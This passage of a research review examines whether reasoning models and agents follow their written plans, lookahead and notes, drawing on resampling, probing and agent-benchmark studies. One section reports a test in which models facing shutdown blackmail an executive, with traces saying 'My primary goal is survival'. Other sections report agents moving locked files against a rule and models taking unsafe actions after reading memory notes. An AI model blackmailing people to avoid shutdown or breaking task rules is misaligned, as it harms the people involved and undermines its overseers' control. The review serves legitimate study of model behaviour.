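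Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces from the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. About 33% were calculations, 16% were plans, and 14% expressed or managed uncertainty, a type that includes changing course. On average, plans and uncertainty sentences changed the answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. The ranking was the same for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model on the same problems.

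Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. The two results are compatible. When forced to answer, the model needs the number that a calculation has just produced. But once it has chosen an approach, it will usually do much the same calculation in every continuation, so resampling ranks the sentence where it chose the approach higher.

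Calculations rarely have replacements that mean something different, so their scores in the ranking are based on fewer continuations and are noisier. But small samples tend to inflate the KL divergence, which would raise the scores of calculations and make the finding harder to detect.

The choice of problems matters more, because no sentence can change the answers much on a problem that the model always solves. These scores therefore describe problems that the model solves only some of the time. Many of the plan sentences also aren't early, because the "plan" label covers any decision about how to proceed, including the switch to decimal in the thirteenth sentence of the trace about 66666 in base 16.

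### Plans that come back after removal

Models often restore an idea after it is deleted, so Macar and colleagues remove it repeatedly. They resample from the plan sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they resample from the new sentence, and they continue until the idea stops coming back. The number of rounds is the plan sentence's resilience.

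One study used a blackmail scenario to test whether plans affect later steps. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. When they removed a sentence once and regenerated the rest of the trace, plans, statements about survival and other kinds of sentence all had roughly equal effects on the outcome. When they counted only the continuations in which the removed idea never returned, plan sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle a threat to expose the affair, had larger effects than the others. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" stopped reappearing after one to four rounds of removal and had almost no effect.

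The method itself produces part of the plans' large effect. A continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle can hardly end with a threat to him, so keeping only those continuations selects the cases in which the model did something else. This would happen even if the written plan only reflected a decision already present in the activations. The low score for survival statements is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail Kyle without mentioning its survival.

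### Why a changed answer is weaker evidence than a followed plan

A sentence can change the answer without working as a plan. Nguyen and colleagues raised distilled models' accuracy on mathematics by forcing them to start the trace with "Okay", which doesn't state any plan. Line 2 of the invented trace might help only because it mentions the overlap, which makes the model less likely to leave it out later, whatever order it works in.

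A plan could determine every later step and still score near zero under resampling, because resampling gives low scores to steps that the model could replace with another route.

A direct test would replace the plan with a different one that also works, such as counting within blocks of 24, and check whether the next steps follow it. There are few such tests on mathematics traces.

The closest evidence comes from a second measure by Bogdan and colleagues, which compares how often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is kept and when it is replaced. One of their problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model planned to "Count the number of 4's in the units place across all page numbers". Keeping that sentence raised the probability that the model would later write "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. It also raised by 0.12 the probability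 that the model would later doubt whether the pages from 440 to 449 were all included.

Here the later text depends on what the plan said, which is much stronger evidence that the model carries out its plan than a change in the answer would be. But the example comes from a single trace, which the researchers picked to illustrate the measure.

The same trace shows that a model can follow a sound plan and still get the wrong answer. The model counted 48 fours in the units place, but there are 49, so it arrived at 89 instead of 90. In one of its last checks, it returned to the hundreds place, where its count was already right.

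Attention patterns give some indirect evidence that later steps use plans. Some of the model's attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which are mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the 1,920 heads. Accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the most concentrated heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the accuracies were closer, at 49% and 53% respectively. Switching off about a quarter of the heads also impairs much besides the model's use of plans.

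In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model takes over for a small number of tokens. Planning words made up 1.9% of the tokens in the base model's own solutions but 33.3% of the tokens that the reasoning model took over. The base model did most of the routine arithmetic. A few planning words could hardly restore the base model's reasoning if they had no effect on its later steps, but the count doesn't measure whether those steps matched the plan.

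### Agents that announce a plan and then act

Researchers have tested plan execution more directly in agents, because an agent's recorded actions can be compared with its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary loop of thinking, acting and reading the result. The plan stayed in the context, but nothing forced the model to follow it. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), web browsing (Mind2Web and WebArena) and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified).

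A program counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the stated order, with any number of extra actions allowed in between. The share of plans followed ranged from 12% to 68% across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B, by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | All plans (%) | Up to 3 steps (%) | 4–5 (%) | 6–7 (%) | 8–10 (%) | More than 10 (%) |
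|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |

The steep fall with length could occur even if agents keep track of long plans. If an agent carried out each step with an independent probability of 80%, it would complete 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Agents may therefore still carry out most of the steps in a long plan.

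The program's judgments are also not very reliable. On 100 ALFWorld runs, it agreed only weakly with each of two human annotators (kappa 0.31 and 0.34). The annotators agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. An agent may also have good reason to depart from its plan, for example when a web page shows that a step is unnecessary.

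Success rates can be compared without deciding what counts as following a plan. Writing a plan first changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 points across the 12 combinations, compared with the same loop without a plan. On ALFWorld, the judged quality of a plan also had almost no correlation with task success. So simply having a plan in the context seems to do little for these agents.

Forcing the agent to follow the plan had a much larger effect. Oota and colleagues built programs that hand out the planned steps one at a time. With one that splits a task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 84%. The workers also add model calls and fresh contexts, which may explain part of the gain.

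*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) comes closest to the swapped-plan test. It covers 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four language models and eight variations of the plan in the agent's instructions. The agent fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations and raised success. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. This could not have happened if they had ignored the plan, so its content changes what these agents do.

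However, researchers wrote these plans, and developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may give less weight to a plan it wrote itself. The benefit of reminders also suggests that a plan's influence fades as more text follows it.

Agents can also be late in doing what they announced. *CivBench* (2026) has models play the strategy game Civilization VI and records the concrete commitments in their planning notes. With partly fulfilled commitments counted as half, the models had carried out 40.8% of their commitments after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after twenty. These figures don't separate commitments the model forgot from those it sensibly dropped when the game changed.

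Short tasks give much higher figures. *AURAL* (2026), a study of speech language models, examined 300 dialogue examples in which a chain of thought states a plan for the reply. An automatic judge rated 91.3% of the replies as fully carrying out their plan. When the researchers paired each plan with a reply from another example, the figure was 6.0%, so the plans were specific enough for the judge to tell matches from mismatches. A good match doesn't show that the plan shaped the reply, because a plan that only described a reply already determined by the activations would match it equally well.

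### When the model has the right procedure and still fails

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a correct plan and asked them to carry it out. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size.

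Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to execute it. Performance didn't improve, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened in Checker Jumping, where the player swaps two sets of coloured checkers. The researchers found this surprising because working out a method should take much more computation than carrying one out.

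The Tower of Hanoi result is weaker evidence about plans than it looks. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models probably knew the algorithm already, and giving it to them would then add little. Small error rates also add up over long solutions. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and a model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts. A model could therefore follow the algorithm and still fail.

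A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the errors, though. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without the supplied algorithm, its first error came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. At a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both puzzles, on average. The model may have been using a less reliable procedure on the larger puzzle.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the study's puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them. These seem to have been versions of River Crossing, a different puzzle from the one used to test supplied algorithms, so the objection doesn't affect that result. Another objection is that the models failed mostly because writing out every move would exceed their token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this on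 the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, which suggests that length was not the main cause of failure there.

These experiments measure how reliably early-2025 models could execute a very long procedure. None of them supplied a different valid algorithm and checked whether the models' moves changed to match it, so the experiments don't show whether a written plan determines which procedure a model uses.

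### Plans that the model hasn't written

A model could also follow a plan that exists only in its activations. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a plan by using probes to predict, at each token of a trace, the next eight tokens, the length of the whole trace and the final answer. They did this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning.

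In one task, Parity, the models decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, which they do by counting through it. In the smaller model, the probe's probability for the right answer was about 0.5, or chance, after the model had counted the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, and it jumped to 0.97 after the last digit. The result for Qwen3-32B was nearly the same. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the probes predicted the answer much earlier, as Boppana and colleagues also found on MMLU.

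The probes also couldn't predict far ahead in the reasoning path. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two positions. The trace's length was also hard to predict on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but there the trace grows with the number of digits, which the model can read from the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon and mostly prepare the next local step.

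This is good evidence that the models don't work out the answers to such problems in advance. It is weaker evidence that they have no plan, since a model could have a plan without knowing the result, as a person does when adding up a long receipt. A decision such as "count the multiples of 6 first" also doesn't determine the exact words or length of the trace, so probes for tokens and length could miss it.

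Probes can also find a plan where there isn't one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but printing the sequence requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that the model doesn't write out. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that

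- causes the model to produce that word or idea later (forward planning), and
- causes it to write earlier text that makes room for it (backward planning).

After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition is met. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital's name, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't cause the model to write "is", and the backward condition fails.

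Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the smallest two always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, they found activation patterns that represent the upcoming noun. Switching these patterns off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. In this task the planned noun does affect the article before it, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

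They found much less planning over longer distances. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified one in advance, but the planned rhyme didn't shape the words leading up to it. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" that did shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

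The same standard weakens some evidence that looks like planning. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small chat models for 60 random guesses at people's heights. As the list grew, activations predicted a number eight tokens ahead more accurately, and by the end they explained nearly all of the variation in one model. The researchers interpret this as a plan that shifts at first and then settles. But the models always chose their most likely next token, so the lists may have fallen into regular patterns, which would be predictable without any plan.

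*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the information a probe can read from their activations. Models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families completed couplets from first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end in the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the probe could predict the rhyme there too. When producing the rhyme, those two models instead used the activation at the last word of the first line, and only changing that activation changed their rhymes.

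## Does the model act on the lookahead and notes it writes?

A model playing a board game often writes out its possible moves and its opponent's possible replies. If it uses this lookahead, it should prefer moves that still look good several turns later. Agents also write notes, for example about which files they are allowed to move, and a useful note should affect the next command. Researchers have tested both lookahead and notes by comparing the text with the choice that follows it, and by editing the text.

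### Search trees from a board game

Chen and colleagues' tournament used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose it partly because it is probably rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory. Each pair of the 27 models played four games. The 14 models with readable traces produced 9,696 traces.

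GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the reasoning model considered making, the second holds the replies it expected, and so on. A person also converted 140 of the traces into trees. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's in 75% of these cases, and the others typically differed by a single move.

The trees were shallow, with the deepest line in a trace averaging between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated that people playing the same game look four to six moves ahead, and further as they gain expertise. The comparison is rough because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred lookahead from the moves people made, while Chen and colleagues read it from the text of the traces.

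Models that considered more first moves won more often, and once the analysis accounted for this, search depth made no measurable difference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a related pattern in chess models trained with reinforcement learning, whose written search grew broader during training while its maximum depth stayed about the same.

### Two rules for choosing a move

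Chen and colleagues compared two rules for predicting the move to test whether the deeper parts of a tree affect the choice. Both rules score board positions with a formula that counts each player's open lines of two, three and four pieces and rewards central squares. The researchers fitted the formula's weights separately for each model and rule.

Suppose a model considers moves A and B and writes out some replies to each. The scores below are invented, and higher is better for the model.

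| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the opponent's possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 or 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule uses only the position right after the model's own move, so it favours A. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, so it values A at −4 and B at 2 and favours B. In longer lines it works backwards from the end, taking the highest value where the model moves and the lowest where the opponent does.

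Both rules then convert the values into probabilities with the formula that turns a network's scores into token probabilities. Here the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it about 0.2%. A rule fits well if it gives high probabilities to the moves the model played.

A third rule mixes the other two:

value = (1 − γ) × (score right after the move) + γ × (value from the replies)

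In the example, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the rule favours A only when γ is below 0.25. Fitting γ to a model's moves therefore estimates how much weight deeper lines have in its choices.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the right move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for people, the tree-search rule fitted better.

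The choices are somewhat less short-sighted than "myopic" suggests. The score after the model's move includes the opponent's open lines, and an opponent with an open three can win on the next turn, so the myopic rule already captures some of what one step of lookahead would find. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's lines also won more games.

The full-tree rule may also fit worse because written trees are incomplete. If a model works out a strong reply to its favourite move but no replies to the others, the rule lowers the value of the favourite alone. To test whether their scoring formula favoured the myopic rule, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a more general one. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model. γ was zero for ten of the 13 models and 0.21 to 0.44 for the other three, so some models may give deeper lines a little weight.

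### Deleting parts of the argument

A rule can predict a move without showing what caused it, so Chen and colleagues also edited traces from three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph as describing the board, analysing a particular move, announcing the decision, or making a general remark, and recorded how many moves ahead each paragraph went. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, closed the trace, and had the model give its move without further reasoning.

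Deleting the concluding paragraphs changed the move in only 0.0% to 2.1% of turns. The researchers also left these paragraphs out of every later test, since the model could otherwise have copied its move from them. They then deleted the branch for the chosen move, which is all the paragraphs that analysed it. As a control, they did the same to the largest branch for a rejected move. The table shows how often the move changed, with the three models in the same order in each cell.

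| Edit, in addition to deleting the conclusion | Chosen move's branch (%) | Largest rejected branch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Paragraphs about the model's own first move restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Paragraphs about the opponent's reply restored too | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The written argument for a move clearly affects whether the model plays it. Still, the models gave the same move without that argument in about 40% to 68% of turns, so the board and the remaining text were often sufficient to produce the move.

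The shallowest paragraphs account for nearly all of the branch's effect. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's reply lowered the change rate by at most another 2.1 points. The models still almost always played their original move, even though the paragraphs that looked further ahead or mixed several depths stayed deleted.

These deletions don't rule out an indirect effect of deep lookahead. A model might work through a long line, conclude that a move "looks strong", and then rely on that verdict. If the verdict mentions only the model's own move, it counts as a shallow paragraph and is put back with the others. The editing experiment therefore shows only that the final choice doesn't depend directly on the deep paragraphs. The fitted rules give some evidence against an indirect effect, because verdicts that came from deep lines should have made the full-tree rule fit better than it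 did.

### Reasoning from another decision

If a model's written arguments influence its choice, an argument written for a different situation should influence it too. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world drawn in text. The model has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, reasons, and moves up, down, left or right.

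The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the opening part of a trace from another in which the model had moved in a different direction, and forced an immediate choice. They did this for 396 mismatched pairs, cutting the transplanted trace after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. At each cut, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that belonged to the prompt.

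The prompt still had some influence. At the latest cut, the model's top choice agreed with the reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, in which the prompt and the reasoning matched. Explicitly instructing the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

The large effect of the earliest cut is surprising because, in ordinary traces, the model gives its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning. The decisions in these pairs may therefore not be typical. Also, much of the early text in a transplanted trace describes the grid rather than arguing for a move, so the model may be choosing its move from the position described there instead of the one in the prompt.

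A second experiment by Okcu and colleagues isolates the effect of a stated conclusion. They added a sentence to the model's own partial trace claiming that, on another look at the grid, its second-choice move was correct. This sentence always switched the model's choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

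So one sentence can change the model's action if it states which action to take. But the model had to choose immediately after reading the sentence. If it had been able to keep reasoning, it might have rechecked the grid and rejected the claim, as reasoning models often do with planted errors.

### Changing one fact in a finished trace

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested a single fact instead of a conclusion. Its agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, manage files by typing commands, and must archive every unlocked log file without ever touching a locked one. The researchers built pairs of histories that differ only in whether one log file starts out locked, and had the model reason about each version separately.

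Qwen3-8B moved the file to the archive in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked, and never when it was locked. When the researchers combined the locked history with the reasoning written for the unlocked one, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved almost identically. Given the reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs with either history. As in the grid world, the action followed the reasoning, even when this broke a rule.

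For the single-fact edit, a program searched the finished reasoning and reversed only the explicit statements about that file, such as "beta.log is locked". It edited 337 traces across the two models, and only one of these edits changed whether the model moved the file.

One Qwen3.5-9B trace shows why. After the edit, the trace listed alpha.log as unlocked, but its conclusion was still not to touch the file, and the agent left it alone.

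The edit did have smaller effects. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B directly whether the file was locked, its answer shifted towards the edited value. The log-probability of moving a locked file also rose, by about 28% of the increase from swapping the whole trace. The program missed statements that used a pronoun or covered several files at once, so some edited traces still contained the original fact. The test therefore measures the effect of an incomplete edit that left some traces contradicting themselves.

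### Why a fact can matter early and not late

Changing the lock value before the model reasoned had a large effect, raising the number of pairs in which Qwen3-8B moved the file from 0 to 45. Changing it in the finished reasoning had almost no effect, because the model had already concluded what to do from it, and the command followed that conclusion. Similarly, in the invented trace about multiples of 6 and 8, changing the 33 in line 3 would probably not change the answer if line 9 already gave the answer as 50.

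Most of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from whether an edit changes the conclusions that the model reads just before it acts. Swapping a whole trace, deleting the argument for a move and adding a sentence that recommends a move all change those conclusions. Editing a single fact or deleting deep branches leaves them in place. Editing a finished trace therefore can't show that the detail was useless when the model wrote it.

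A stronger test would change the detail earlier and let the model write the rest of its reasoning. The paired lock histories come close to this, and there the fact clearly mattered. For deep lookahead, the test would remove a long line before the model has judged the move, then let it continue. Chen and colleagues always asked for the move immediately, so the poor fit of the full-tree rule is still the best evidence that deep lines didn't shape the judgments.

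### Notes from earlier steps

Agents can also reuse what they wrote at earlier steps. In the file task, a background job sometimes locks an unlocked file or unlocks a locked one. It announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, 1.4% to 2.3% did, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt.

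Seeing its old reasoning helped the agent more when it wasn't reasoning at the current step, and when episodes were twice as long. But old reasoning can go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had the background job lock it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases if it could see its old reasoning and in 10 if it couldn't. When it could see its old reasoning and also reasoned afresh, it moved the file in 21. So old reasoning affects the agent's actions, even when it is wrong.

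The content of a note also matters. In 400 decisions made without fresh reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B broke the lock rule 39 times with no notes, 24 times with only the sentences that stated a lock value, 13 times with only the sentences about what to do, and 4 times with the full notes. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-8B, which had 18, 14, 12 and 6 violations across the same four conditions. Part of the improvement came from the agents attempting fewer moves.

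When the researchers inserted an accurate table of every file's lock status and location just before the command, Qwen3-8B still targeted a locked file in 32% of its attempts, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning in this task both works out the current state and connects it to a permitted command, and the table supplies only the state.

Studies of longer-term memory differ on how much agents rely on notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) gave agents full records of past tasks and condensed summaries or rules of thumb. Altering the full records changed the agents' behaviour substantially, but altering the condensed versions did not.

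*The Memory Trap* (2026), by contrast, found that every model tested took more unsafe actions with notes it had written about earlier, harmless interactions than with no memory. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 0.05 for Claude Fable 5. In one version, a user had told the model to prioritise speed on one occasion. Depending on the model, a judge classified 77% to 99% of the notes about this as standing goals. A note that amounts to an instruction may have more effect than a general lesson from past tasks. That would fit the file experiments, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test it.

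### Why deep lookahead might have so little effect

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the four-in-a-row results, all of which could be partly true. One is that the network can't easily find the end of each line of play among thousands of tokens, compare the replies, and carry the result back to the first move. Attention may be bad at this when the relevant passages are far apart.

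A transformer can use lookahead to choose a move, at least when its training is narrow. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) follows the internal computation of a network that plays chess. In one position, the network gave up a knight to set up checkmate by a rook on the next move, and activations that represented the rook's attack contributed to its choice of the knight move. This lookahead happened inside the network, though, so it doesn't show that a language model can use lookahead written out across a long trace.

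Models may also have learned to choose moves in a different way, such as by reacting to the most obvious threat, which often works in this game. Thinking ahead takes effort for people, and they tend to stop when it no longer helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models lack this pressure to stop, so deep lines can stay in their traces without affecting any decision.

The last explanation is that ignoring deep lines is sensible. To look four moves ahead, a model has to keep track of a board that exists only in its text. If it updated the board correctly 90% of the time after each move, the position after four moves would be right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It would also have to guess the opponent's replies. Past some depth, the model could play better by relying on the score right after its own move than by trusting its deep lines.

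Chen and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. If models discount their deeper lines because their board tracking is unreliable, models that track the board more accurately should give those lines more weight. Better tracking alone shouldn't have that effect if the network can't carry values back through the text.

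## When a model drops a subgoal, is it giving up too soon?

In the invented trace about multiples of 6 and 8, the model might count the multiples of 6, write "Alternatively, I could list the numbers", and never return to its other two subgoals. We can't tell from the word "Alternatively" alone whether the model sensibly dropped a plan that had already failed or threw away useful work on one that would have succeeded.

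Underthinking means leaving a line of reasoning that could still have led to a correct answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They studied some of the earliest open reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics and science questions.

### More switches in wrong answers

Wang, Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to divide each trace into "thoughts" by finding phrases such as "alternatively" and classifying whether each one marked a real change of approach. On average, wrong answers contained 418% more thought switches than right ones and were 225% longer.

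Difficulty could explain this, since the models also switched more on the harder levels of MATH-500, and a model that can't solve a problem will probably try many approaches before failing. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the abandoned thoughts could have worked. They gave two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models the problem, one thought and the correct answer, and asked them to carry the thought through and rate their confidence out of 2. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave a 2. By this measure, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often near the start.

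The judges' mistakes make that figure hard to interpret. In a test on 90 thoughts, they accepted 82.9% of the correct ones and rejected 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they wrongly accepted about 18%. The more thoughts a wrong answer contains, the more chances they have to make that mistake. If their errors were independent, they would accept at least one of six incorrect thoughts 70% of the time (1 − 0.818⁶). Errors on the same problem are probably related, which would lower this probability. But the judges also knew the correct answer, and they may sometimes have solved the problem without help from the thought. Underthinking could therefore be much less common than the 70% figure suggests.

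### The underthinking score

Wang, Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a wrong answer comes after its first correct thought:

score = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the length of wrong answer i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer contains no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer adds nothing to the score.

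In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens containing 25 thoughts. In the first thought, which ended after 411 tokens, it recognised that the problem's equations resembled those of two ellipses. The judges accepted this thought as a route to the answer, but the model moved on and eventually guessed. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946.

Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model and benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 on the hardest MATH-500 problems and 0.37 on AIME 2024, but the AIME figure is an average over only eight answers, the ones it got wrong out of 30. The score rises with every token written after the first correct thought ends, whether the model spends those tokens on one other approach or on twenty, so it doesn't count switches.

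### A penalty on switching

To keep models on one line of reasoning for longer, Wang, Liu and colleagues lowered the scores of switch words for a limited time:

new z(v) = z(v) − α, if v is a switch word and the current thought is less than β tokens old

All other scores stay the same. They set α to 3 and β to 600. Subtracting 3 from a score divides the odds of that word by about 20, so an "Alternatively" with a 30% probability would fall to about 2%. After 600 tokens, the word regains its usual probability. The model can therefore change approach more easily than it could under an outright ban.

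The table shows averages over 32 answers per problem, without and with the penalty.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Switch words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, hardest level | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 |
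| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but larger drops in switching didn't consistently bring larger gains. The largest gain came with the smallest drop. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than half as many switch words and gained one percentage point, about ten attempts out of 960. Most of the gains are also no larger than the variation between settings. On the AIME problems used to choose α and β, extending the penalty from 600 to 700 tokens lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 37.1%.

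The penalty also did little to change the answers that stayed wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview's underthinking score on AIME 2024 fell from 40.6 to 35.8 (out of 100), but this version of the score counts right answers as zero, so higher accuracy alone lowers it. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the average score for wrong answers alone, which was about 66 before the penalty and 64 after.

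### Reversing selected switches

A penalty on all early switches also discourages the sensible ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to reverse only the bad ones. When a model writes a phrase such as "Alternatively", a process reward model, which is trained to rate steps of reasoning, scores the thought the model is leaving. The program intervenes only if the score is above 0.7. It then deletes the switch, goes back to the end of the thought and inserts a message that starts "Wait, this seems like a promising idea" and tells the model to keep exploring.

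Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B and four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons across five math benchmarks, including gains of 4.1 to 11.2 points on AIME 2024, 10.0 to 23.3 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 to 2.0 on MATH-500. Traces on AIME 2024 became shorter for four of the five models.

These gains are much larger than the penalty's, but the AIME figures look noisier than averages over 32 answers per problem, which is how the paper describes them. All ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 40.0%, 66.7% and 86.7%, as they would be if each model had answered each of the 30 problems once. Ten averages over 960 answers each would rarely all come out that way. If these are single runs, a ten-point gain means three more problems solved.

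The reward model also adds outside information, since it may identify good thoughts that the model writing the trace cannot. The gains therefore suggest that some abandoned thoughts were worth finishing, but they don't show that the model writing the trace could have detected this. Inserting the same encouragement after randomly chosen switches would show how much the reward model's choices matter.

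Zhang, Wu and colleagues also measured how common underthinking is, but they defined it by length, for example as any thought under 100 tokens. By this definition, a model that correctly rejects an idea within 50 tokens is underthinking.

### Training a model to stay

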